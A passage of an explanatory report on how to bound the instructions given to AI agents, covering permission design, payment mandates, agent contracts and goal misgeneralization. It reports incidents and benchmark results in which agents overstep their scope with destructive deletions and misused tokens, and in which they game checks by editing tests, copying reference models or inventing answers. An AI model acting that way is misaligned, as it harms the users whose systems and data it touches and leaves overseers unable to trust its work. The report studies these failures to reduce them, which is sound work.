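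Suppose the right action is to delete preview 311. An agent that deletes only that preview achieves a safe success. If it deletes preview 318, it has hit the wrong target. If it deletes preview 311 with a command that also removes the attached database, it has exceeded the scope. A run can involve both errors, and either one means the agent crossed a boundary.

### What the agents did

The table compares the two ends of each scale. The last three columns cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

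| Wording | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest action | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Vaguest action | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Exact target | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest target | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Contained system | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared or live system | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

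Naming the target mattered most. Multiplying the share of runs in which agents acted by their safe success rate gives the share of all runs that ended well:

exact target: 0.709 × 0.679 ≈ 48%
vaguest target: 0.595 × 0.086 ≈ 5%

By the same method, agents crossed a boundary in about 23% of all runs when the target was exact and 54% when it was vaguest. Even with an exact name, almost a third of the actions crossed a boundary.

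Telling agents that the system was shared or live made almost no difference. That is worrying, because a careful person would slow down. But the experiment changed only the wording, not the system, so an agent that inspected the system would have found no added danger. This may explain part of the result.

The next table covers all runs except in its fourth column, which shows how often agents crossed a boundary when they acted.

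| Harness and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary | Crossed, when it acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

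In the headline result, agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 crossed boundaries most often overall, yet it was no less accurate than Claude Haiku 4.5 when it acted. Haiku crossed fewer because it stopped more often, usually to ask a question.

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer. An agent that finds three previews matching "the old one" can ask which to delete, but a dangerous setting doesn't suggest a particular question. Similarly, agents in AM-Bench rarely asked a question when a constraint was missing.

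How often agents exceeded the scope also varied with the kind of system, from 16.0% of runs on software releases to 59.8% on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. Many tasks in the last two groups involve changing something that several services share. For example, to remove the web address of one preview, an agent might edit the file that also directs customers to the ticket shop.

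These rates don't predict how often agents cause accidents at work. Only 8 of the 32 wordings name the target exactly, and most people probably name it exactly more often than that. Each task also has only one approved solution, so the scoring may penalize a reasonable alternative. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and much stronger ones are now available. The comparison between wordings is more useful than the overall failure rate, because the agents and systems stayed the same while the wording changed.

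### From access control to a bounded instruction

Ji and colleagues took their three variables from attribute-based access control, a method that the US standards agency NIST has described for deciding whether software should allow a request. It considers four attributes: the subject (who is asking), the action, the object and the environment. A rule at the ticket company might be:

allow if subject = cleanup agent
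and action = delete
and object = a preview whose proposal has closed
and environment = test servers

Clarity of action corresponds to the action, certainty of target to the object, and reach to the environment. Reach is the loosest match because it also covers whether anyone can undo the damage. An access system would normally refuse a request with no object, but the agents in UnderSpecBench often chose an object themselves.

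The experiment kept the subject fixed because the agent always acted with the user's authority. The PocketOS incident suggests that a brief should cover the subject too, because that agent used a token created for a different job. Applied to the engineer's five words, the four attributes give this:

| Attribute | "Clean up the old deployments" | Bounded instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Clean up" | Delete. Keep attached databases and files, and leave shared settings alone. |
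| Object | "The old deployments" | Previews 311, 318 and 324, and nothing else. |
| Environment | Not stated | The "preview" area on the test servers. Check the server's name before each deletion. |
| Subject | Not stated | Use only the token called "preview-cleanup". If it fails, stop and ask me. |

This version names each preview, unlike the earlier, fuller brief, but the engineer doesn't have to compile the list by hand. An agent with read-only access could propose a list, and the engineer could remove anything that looks wrong before a second agent deletes the previews still on it.

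A template for risky operations should probably require at least the action, target and environment. These entries can be short, and a routine job that changes nothing important doesn't need them. But neither UnderSpecBench nor the removal experiments tested whether such headings get people to write this information down.

### Written limits, permissions, approvals and backups

A written limit works only if the agent still has it in its context, interprets it correctly and follows it. Each of those conditions may have failed in one of the three main incidents. Access permissions don't depend on the model in the same way. Read-only access would have let Yue's agent suggest deletions without making any, and a separate development database would have protected Lemkin's records.

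But people have to specify permissions too, and they can leave gaps there as easily as in a brief. The PocketOS token allowed far more than managing web addresses required. Permissions can also be too coarse. One that lets an agent delete previews probably lets it delete "demo" as well, unless somebody thinks to exclude it. The written brief still has to mention that exception.

Asking a person to approve each action catches some of these mistakes if the person reads the request. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands may not look closely at the next. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved for shared systems and allowing more autonomy on tasks that affect only one contained object.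 The software should require approval before an irreversible action instead of relying on the model to request it.

Approval has to come before the action. Fadilpašić (2026), in *I broke something*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, too fast for anyone watching the screen to save most of them.

Backups and delayed deletion work even when nobody anticipated the mistake. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to commands sent by programs. The delay has few drawbacks, but it only helps if someone notices the loss within two days. Customers would report a missing ticket shop within minutes, but the sales team might not open "demo" until its next presentation a week later.

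A narrow token and a deletion delay would therefore protect the engineer better than another page of instructions. Both work best when the server enforces them, since an agent may be able to change settings on the computer where it runs. Once they are in place, the most useful addition to the brief is the exact list of previews.

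## Formal grants of authority: powers of attorney, payment mandates and agent contracts

Some written grants of authority work like a narrow access token, in that someone other than the agent can read the limits and refuse a request that exceeds them. Banks have long checked powers of attorney this way, and payment companies are building an equivalent for AI agents that shop. Two researchers have also proposed a contract that the software around an agent would enforce.

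### The statutory power of attorney

In a power of attorney, one person (the principal) authorizes another to act for them, for example to sell a house or run a bank account. The second person is called the agent in American law and the human agent in this report.

The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model law that US states can adopt, written by NCCUSL, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft such laws. Nearly all states had once followed an earlier model, but it did not address matters such as gifts and the human agent's conduct, and most states added their own differing rules. The 2006 Act covers these matters and includes an optional standard form.

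The form first lists 13 subjects, such as real property, taxes, and banks. The principal initials each subject the human agent may handle, or initials a single line that covers them all. Each label refers to a detailed definition in the Act, so the form can stay short. Justia, an online publisher of legal texts, reproduces Utah's version.

A second list contains riskier acts, which the human agent may not do unless the principal initials them separately. In the Vermont Legislature's *Sample POA Form* (2022), these include making gifts and changing a trust, with a warning that such acts could "significantly reduce your property". Initialing all 13 subjects doesn't grant any of these acts, so a principal who never thinks about gifts has not allowed them.

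Suppose George initials "Banks" and "Taxes" on a power of attorney form that names his daughter Ruth as his agent. She can pay his tax bill from his account. She can't sell his house, because he left "Real Property" blank, and she can't give her son $5,000 of George's money, because gifts need their own initials. A bank clerk can check this in a minute. But if Ruth withdraws $5,000 in cash and says it is for roof repairs, the clerk can't tell from the form whether that is true.

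The Act deals with such cases by imposing duties on Ruth. She must follow her father's reasonable expectations as far as she knows them, and otherwise act in his best interest. She must also act in good faith and stay within her authority. George can't waive these three duties, but he can change others, such as the duty to keep records of every transaction. George, his close relatives and the bank can ask a court to review Ruth's conduct, and if she has broken the rules, the court can make her restore the money.

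### Banks that refuse a valid document

An agent can't use a power of attorney at a bank that won't accept it. A 2002 survey of lawyers' groups drew 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions. According to NCCUSL, 63% of respondents occasionally had difficulty getting a power of attorney accepted, and 17% frequently did. These are shares of respondents, not of documents. The survey predates the Act, so it can't show whether the Act helped.

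The Act protects banks that accept a power of attorney and penalizes those that refuse one without good reason. A bank that accepts a notarized power of attorney in good faith can rely on it even if Ruth is exceeding her authority, as long as the bank doesn't actually know that she is. George bears the loss and would have to recover it from her. The bank has seven business days to accept the document or ask for more, such as Ruth's sworn statement of the facts or a lawyer's opinion. It can't insist on its own form. If it refuses wrongly, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the legal costs. The bank may refuse if it believes in good faith that Ruth lacks the authority, or if it reports suspected abuse.

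Because banks don't have to investigate, rules that make them more likely to accept a power of attorney could also make it easier to misuse. The Act's drafters cite growing national concern about the financial abuse of vulnerable people and rely on the separate initials and court review to limit such abuse.

States can choose to penalize only the refusal of the statutory form. In such a state, a bank could refuse a privately drafted document without penalty under the Act, even if it grants exactly the same powers. The benefit of standardization is clearer here than in construction or hospitals, because it comes entirely from using the recognized form.

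### How a payment mandate works

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets shops and payment companies check what a user has authorized an agent to buy. It uses two signed documents, a *Checkout Mandate* for the items and the shop and a *Payment Mandate* for the money. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed mandate authorizes one particular purchase. A user who is present at the time of purchase approves the closed mandates directly. Otherwise, the user signs open mandates in advance and the agent later signs the closed ones.

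The documentation includes a sample purchase of limited-edition sneakers with the user absent.

| Limit | Open mandates | Purchase | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair of gold SuperShoe sneakers | One pair | Merchant |
| Recipient | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant | Merchant and credential provider |
| Price | At most 20,000 cents | 19,900 cents | Credential provider |
| Expiry | One hour after signing | Agent signs the payment after 13 seconds | Merchant and credential provider |

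The credential provider is the company that supplies the payment details, such as a digital wallet. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary software and not a language model, shows them to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar. The signed mandates name the agent's own cryptographic key, so another program can't use them, as the agent in the PocketOS incident did with a token it found.
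2. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the items and price.
3. The agent signs the closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
4. The credential provider compares the payment with the user's limits and issues a payment token. The card network may check them too.
5. The merchant compares the cart with the user's limits and starts the payment.
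6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, and the merchant and processor send signed receipts.

The price check is simple arithmetic:

19,900 ≤ 20,000

If delivery added $5, the total would be 20,400 cents and the credential provider would have to reject it. The merchant or credential provider can also return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase in person.

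The user signed the mandates at 02:12:37 UTC on 28 April 2026, so the same purchase would fail after 03:12:37. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. An hour is enough for shoes in stock, but an agent waiting for concert tickets to go on sale might need a mandate that lasts weeks. A power of attorney under the Uniform Act doesn't expire with age unless the document sets an end date.

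### Where a mandate can still go wrong

Even numerical limits need agreed units. AP2 requires price ranges to be in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. It doesn't specify a unit for a budget covering several purchases, and the example there is 1000.00. Under that budget, a program that counts the $199 sneakers as 19,900 cents would reject them, while one that counts in dollars would accept them. Developers could spread this inconsistency by copying the examples, as lawyers spread the pari passu clause, but it would be far easier to fix.

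A budget also requires the credential provider or network to keep a running total, because a single shop can't tell what the agent has spent elsewhere.

A harder problem is working out what the user wants before anyone signs, and AP2's specification doesn't cover how an agent does this. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price fit into fields, but no field covers "close to the main stage", so the agent would have to turn it into something like a list of acceptable seats.

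The agent must repeat the planned purchase back to the user. But if the plan includes seats behind a pillar and the user doesn't notice, every later check will pass. Mandates therefore protect users from an agent that exceeds its signed limits, but offer less protection from a misunderstanding written into those limits.

Developers can add a new kind of limit by defining its name, its fields and a procedure for checking them. For example, a user might want to buy only shoes that the shop will take back within 30 days. The sample cart mentions a 30-day return policy, but AP2 defines no limit based on return policies. A company could define one, but it would help only at shops whose software can check it.

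The mandates and receipts can show what each party agreed to, but AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve a dispute or who should bear the loss. The power of attorney statute explicitly specifies who bears the loss. AP2 also doesn't yet cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another.

### Adoption and rival formats

Google released AP2 version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, adding support for purchases made in the user's absence, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for passwordless login standards. AP2's documentation still described version 0.2 in August.

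The FIDO Alliance has divided the work between two groups. One, initially chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, deals with how users delegate actions to agents. The other, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, deals with payments.

Few companies seem to be using AP2 for real purchases. In late July, Lumar (2026), which sells website-auditing software, classed AP2's adoption as "early pilots", noting long lists of partners but no verified production use by a third party.

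Google describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as a compatible standard that the two companies developed together and are also giving to FIDO. It creates a tamper-proof log of what users authorized their agents to do. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has published a separate draft framework. It would give the parties to a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorized (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026).

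PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are preparing for that outcome by trying to make their agent protocols work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains where to put AP2's two documents in messages that follow the Universal Commerce Protocol, a broader format for online shopping.

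FIDO and EMVCo are industry bodies, so they can publish a format but can't compel a shop to accept it the way a state can compel a bank to accept a power of attorney.

### Agent Contracts

Spending limits also matter inside a company, where no bank or shop is involved. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an engineering team whose research system had no budget or stopping rule. Two of its agents got stuck for eleven days asking each other for clarification, and the team received a $47,000 bill.

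Ye and Tan propose a contract with seven components:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

For the ticket company's cleanup job, they might look like this.

| Symbol | Component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Accepted inputs | Preview numbers and closing dates |
| O | Required output and minimum quality | A list of deletions in a fixed format |
| S | Permitted skills and tools | Read the code repository, delete previews |
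| R | Resource budgets | 50,000 tokens and 50 calls to other programs |
| T | Start time and duration | One hour from the start |
| Φ | Success criteria, each with a weight | See below |
| Ψ | Termination conditions | A budget runs out, the hour passes, the engineer cancels, or an error makes it impossible to continue |

The agent must stay within every budget separately, so it can't trade unused tokens for extra calls. The contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. The notation has a small inconsistency, because an agent that uses exactly 50,000 tokens satisfies the budget under one formula (consumption ≤ budget) and violates it under another (consumption ≥ budget).

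The success test adds up the weights of the conditions that the agent met:

sum of weights for conditions met ≥ threshold

Suppose the engineer assigns a weight of 0.5 to deleting every stale preview, 0.3 to leaving all other deployments running and 0.2 to an accurate list, with a threshold of 0.7. An agent that deletes the payments service along with the previews can still score 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the contract counts as fulfilled. AM-Bench avoids this by requiring both completion and compliance. The engineer could also avoid it by setting the threshold to 1, or by weighting only criteria that the company is willing to trade off against one another.

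Ye and Tan enforce the budgets in two ways. The prompt includes the remaining budget, but the agent may ignore it. Separate software counts what the agent uses and stops it when a budget runs out. The software normally receives a model call's token count only after the call ends, so it can't prevent one call from using a very large number of tokens, but it can block the next call.

An agent that delegates to others must divide its own budget among them. If it has 100,000 tokens and keeps a 10% reserve, three helpers with equal shares would get 30,000 each. If one finishes after using 20,000, the unused 10,000 goes into a shared pool with the reserve.

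### What the contract experiments found

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 models from 2025. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. Agents with a contract were limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision. Those without one had no token limit and could use up to six rounds.

| Measure | With contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
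| Average tokens | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average rounds | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The agents with contracts used 90% fewer tokens. They also solved five fewer problems, which could be chance, but a sample of 70 is too small to rule out a real loss. Even if the loss is real, the contract looks worthwhile for a company that cares mainly about cost, because tokens per solved problem fell from about 58,000 to 6,500.

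The token budget probably contributed little to this saving. The variance that Ye and Tan report implies that no run with a contract used more than about 30,000 of the 50,000 tokens allowed. As with I-PASS, the experiment tested several changes at once, and the saving must have come mostly from the others, such as fewer rounds and prompts that reminded agents to economize.

In the second experiment, three agents worked in sequence to research 50 topics. Ye and Tan report that delegated budgets never added up to more than the total, which is unsurprising because software can check the sum before the work starts. One agent with an allocation of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The variance in quality was about 27 times as high without contracts as with them, but only 1.4 times as high after the researchers excluded one disastrous run without a contract.

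In a smaller test, agents wrote urgent messages for 24 crises. Contracts reduced token use by 23% with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything.

The last experiment compared three contracts on 50 logic puzzles. Agents solved 70% with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, 76% with a little reasoning and 60 seconds, and 86% with more reasoning and 90 seconds. Under the 30-second limit, 26% of attempts ran out of time, so a tight limit can cause failures.

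None of these experiments depended on anyone else using the same contract, so a company could adopt it alone and get most of the benefit. A payment mandate, by contrast, is useless if no shop can read it.

### Dividing work until each part can be checked

A budget limits what an agent spends, but the delegator still has to judge the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task until someone can verify each part. They expect easily verified tasks, such as mathematical proofs, to need little trust in whoever does them. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive supervision.

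Suppose the ticket company wants a better seat map. The engineer might divide the job into parts that software can test, such as loading the map in under two seconds and showing every sold seat as unavailable. Whether customers find the map pleasant to use is still a matter of taste, no matter how many parts there are. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such subjective tasks usually need a person to specify what is wanted and give repeated feedback. The whole can also fail even when every part passes, for example if the map loads quickly and shows the right seats but customers can't find the button to buy one.

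Dividing the work can also create more handovers where meaning gets lost. A user might ask for a "family-friendly" concert, the first agent might pass this on as "before 8 p.m.", and the next might book a loud club night at six. Software could still keep the booking within budget by adding up spending across the chain of agents, but it has no comparable way to check that the meaning has been preserved. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't break a firm rule, so small misunderstandings can spread quickly down a chain. They want agents to recognize when a permitted request is still ambiguous and to question it.

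### Which limits software can check

The three forms use some limits that software can check reliably and others that depend on human judgment.

| Limit | What software can check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Whether the total is within the cap | Whether the purchase was worth the price |
| Time | Whether the authority has expired | Whether the action still makes sense |
| Recipients | Whether the recipient is on the list | Whether the right names are on it |
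| Tools | Whether the contract allows this tool | Whether the agent is using it for the right purpose |
| Quality | A test result or a score | Whether the score reflects what the user values |
| Intent | Whether the user approved the text | Whether the text matches what the user meant |
| Reasonableness | Almost nothing | Whether the action was sensible in the circumstances |

The first four are easy to check because the writer has already made the difficult decision, such as which shops to trust. A quality requirement can look equally precise without being so. Ye and Tan give the example of a code review that must correctly identify 80% of the problems. Software can compare a score with 0.8, but calculating the score requires someone to know how many problems there are. In their experiment, language models graded the work, so whether it was good enough depended on another model's judgment.

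Writers can sometimes replace a judgment with a list or a number, as with the concert seats. This works well when the writer knows what to include, but badly when the agent is meant to deal with things nobody predicted. George can't list every repair his house will need over the next ten years, so the law gives Ruth some discretion and lets a court decide afterwards whether she used it properly. An AI agent can't repay losses, so a company that gives one similar discretion would need to decide in advance who reviews the agent's choices and who pays for the bad ones.

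## Clear instructions that agents do not follow, and goal misgeneralization

Software can check a price cap or an expiry date, but many limits in a brief work only if the agent follows them. Agents sometimes don't, even when the wording is plain, as in the Replit incident, where the agent violated a code freeze. One possible reason is that the agent learned a slightly different goal in training from the one its developers intended. Researchers first demonstrated this problem, called goal misgeneralization, in simple video games, where they could change one thing at a time.

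### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The agent earned 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent had to learn general skills rather than memorize a route. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

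Once the agent played well, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right. Going right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so its training scores could not show the difference.

The agent still picked up many coins that happened to lie in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small gap is little evidence that the trained agent was aiming for the coin, because it may have been better at avoiding hazards.

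Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall rather than simply going right. When they let it pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases. When they placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to fetch it in the test, and increasing that share helped further.

In a related experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The goal in training could have been defined by either colour or shape, much as the engineer's "old" could have meant either age or disuse.

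### Correct feedback and a wrong goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues argue in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that a correct specification does not guarantee a correct goal. Their "specification" is the scoring rule that developers use in training, not the brief for a task. CoinRun's rule was correct because the agent earned points only for the coin.

In their argument, the same training could produce either a system that pursues the intended goal or one that pursues a substitute. If both score equally well in every training situation, the scores can't favour either. Which one the developers get depends on chance and on the patterns that this kind of system learns most easily. The difference appears only in situations where the two goals require different actions.

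The definition of goal misgeneralization covers only systems that can still do the intended task, so an agent that gets stuck or acts at random has a different problem. A flawed scoring rule is also a separate problem, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that it can occur together with a misgeneralized goal.

In one example from Shah and colleagues that is especially relevant to briefs, an agent in a 3D game had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a partner that knew the order. The researchers then substituted a partner that always visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and kept losing points. It could see the losses but had not learned to use them to correct its course.

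The other example involves Gopher, a large language model. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues about sums such as j + o − 6, each with two unknowns, and an instruction to give the answer once it knew all the values. When the sum was 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" Here the misleading pattern came from the prompt, where every sample included questions. A template that comes with very similar sample briefs could mislead an agent in the same way. The delegator could probably fix that by varying the samples, which isn't possible when the pattern comes from training.

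Many of these examples were designed to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so they can't show how common it is. Evidence about today's language-model agents is less direct because outsiders rarely know what their training contained. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, suggests that training on feedback may reward work that looks correct instead of work that is correct. The two usually coincide on easy tasks, but over a long task, a small difference between them could affect many later actions before anyone notices.

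### What a template can change

An agent receives a brief after training, so the brief's effect depends on how the agent has learned to respond to text. Adding a line to a template helps only to the extent that the agent has learned to follow such lines in that kind of situation.

The CoinRun agent is an extreme case because it had never learned to follow written instructions. Writing "fetch the coin" on the screen would have been useless. Language models have learned from many written instructions, so a template can influence their behavior much more.

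Defenders of templates can reply that an explicit goal makes an unusual task more like the ones covered in training. An agent may never have seen the ticket company's servers, but it has probably seen many requests to delete only the items on a list. Naming the previews gives the agent that familiar task, so it doesn't have to judge what is "old".

This reply is reasonable, but it assumes the agent learned to follow the text itself. Suppose every training task came with a written description and a set of correct tests. An agent that learned to follow the description would earn the same reward as one that learned to pass the tests. A brief that contradicts its tests would then be like a level with the coin moved, and clearer wording might or might not be enough.

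Developers can address goal misgeneralization during training, before anyone delegates work to the agent. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a 2023 project by Starace explored using written task descriptions in training to steer agents toward the intended goal. The 2025 paper's own method trains agents more often on situations where the intended goal and its substitutes call for different behaviour, as they did in the CoinRun levels with moved coins.

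### Tests that contradict the brief

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created such a conflict by altering the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written descriptions. For instance, the ticket company's description might set the refund on a $40 ticket at $36 while a test expects $35. A correct program would fail that test, so an agent that passes all the tests must have departed from the description or tampered with the tests. Either is an example of reward hacking, or specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way nobody intended.

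The researchers used 103 small tasks, each a single function, and 349 larger ones from real software projects, and they varied the instructions. The loosest version told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, and the next dropped the request to pass them. The strictest told the agent to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. Every version prohibited changes to the tests. On the original small tasks, with correct tests, the wording made no significant difference to performance, so the strict version seems to have little downside.

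Anthropic has measured similar behaviour for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives violation rates on impossible tasks with and without an instruction against such shortcuts.

| Source | Tasks | Model | Looser or no instruction | Explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Small programs | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
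| Zhong and colleagues | Small programs | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Larger projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Larger projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Using a computer's screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
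| *Reward Hacking* | Using a computer's screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Explicit wording reduced violations in seven of the eight rows. The exception, Claude Opus 4.6 on screen tasks, may be due to chance. These rates come from tasks that an agent can't complete honestly, so they would greatly overestimate violations in ordinary work.

GPT-5's large improvement on small programs is partly due to a defect in the loosest brief, which gave two incompatible instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 still violated the description more than 85% of the time even without the instruction to pass the tests. Only more explicit guidance about flawed tests lowered the rate.

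On the larger projects, GPT-5 broke a clear instruction in more than half of its runs, even with the strictest wording. The agents also had more tools on these tasks, and Zhong and colleagues found that more elaborate harnesses generally led to more violations. They suspect this is because the models did most of their later training with tools. Agents broke the rules more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the explanation.

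To see what this might mean for a company, suppose that one task in 100 has a test that contradicts its description. Over 1,000 larger tasks, GPT-5's rates would give

looser wording: 10 × 0.66 = 6.6 violations
strictest wording: 10 × 0.54 = 5.4 violations

Preventing one violation in 1,000 tasks is worth a sentence in a template, but most of the problem remains.

### Bans that name the shortcut

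Agents also take shortcuts outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a sales agent was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and could reach it only by recording invalid sales. Telling the models not to do this reduced violations there to almost zero. Across all eight settings, an explicit ban reduced violations for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely broke the rules even without one.

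The same kind of ban had much less effect on programming problems with one incorrect test. By contrast, GPT-5 dropped to 1% in ImpossibleBench, which drew on the same collection of problems. Its wording also included instructions for handling a bad test, which may have helped, but the studies differed in other ways too.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. After the training, the models broke the rules 32% to 170% more often. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere. The training had included mathematics and coding, so explicit bans seem to work least well where training most strengthened the unwanted behaviour, which fits the argument about templates. However, some models had previously lacked the skill to get far enough in the harder settings to break the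 rules, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability.

Each ban in this study named the exact shortcut the researchers were measuring. A delegator rarely knows which shortcut an agent will find, so a general "Constraints" heading would probably achieve less.

### A structured rewrite that made no difference

An agent can take a shortcut even when its instructions specifically prohibit it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 almost always took a shortcut on one research engineering task. The agent had to make a training program run faster without materially changing the model the program produced. It could get an excellent score by copying a finished reference model and skipping the training.

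An independent software engineer repeated the test in *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. With the original brief, o3 took a shortcut in all ten runs. Adding a sentence that prohibited copying the model did not help. The engineer then had a tool rewrite the whole brief under headings for the task, requirements and constraints, scoring, and instructions. The new version repeated the ban and explicitly required the program to train a model, but o3 kept taking the shortcut.

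That rewrite resembles a standard task specification. It failed because o3 was not missing any information, or at least none that the headings supplied. METR had also tried several other wordings, with little success, and *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* likewise found that o3 often broke the rules even when told not to.

One short addition did work. When the engineer warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 took a shortcut in only three of ten runs. Chance would produce a difference that large only about three times in 1,000. The warning added no information about the task, but o3 had described the task as a kind of scored contest, and the threat of disqualification suited that setting. When the engineer rephrased the brief as a casual request from a colleague, without the warning, the shortcuts returned. The test covered one task and one 2025 model,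 and another language model judged the runs, so it does not show that every template needs a threat. But it does suggest that an agent's response can depend more on what kind of situation the text resembles than on how completely the text states the rules.

None of these experiments proves that the agents had misgeneralized goals. If o3's training included tests that rewarded shortcuts, its developers rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the training tests were sound and o3 learned to value the score instead of the work, that would be goal misgeneralization. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations because they had no access to the leading models' training.

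### Letting the agent stop

A stopping rule works better when the harness gives the agent a way to stop. In the main ImpossibleBench runs on larger projects, agents had instructions to stop if they found a contradictory test, but the harness reported each failed submission and let the run continue. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. In the earlier calculation, GPT-5's new rate would mean about one violation in 1,000 tasks instead of five.

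Permission to leave something unfinished can also help. In one setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, an agent had to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them was empty. Agents sometimes invented an answer. When the prompt told them to skip anything they couldn't do, every model except Grok invented an answer in less than 3% of runs, and Grok did so in 7%.

A template can include both measures, as the stopping rule in the ticket company's full brief does. The engineer would also need to make sure that a stopped run reaches a person and that the harness doesn't restart it.

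Zhong and colleagues also tried limiting access to the tests. Hiding them reduced violations to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved more of their performance, and helped most with models that usually broke the rules by editing tests. As with other tests, an agent can satisfy an executable specification without doing what the writer wanted, so it seems sensible to keep a few acceptance checks where the agent can't see them.

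Reviewing agents' logs afterwards catches some of the violations that explicit wording does not prevent. Language models given this task detected 86% to 89% of violations on the small programs but only 42% to 65% on the larger projects, where explicit wording had also worked less well.

### Drift from a stated goal

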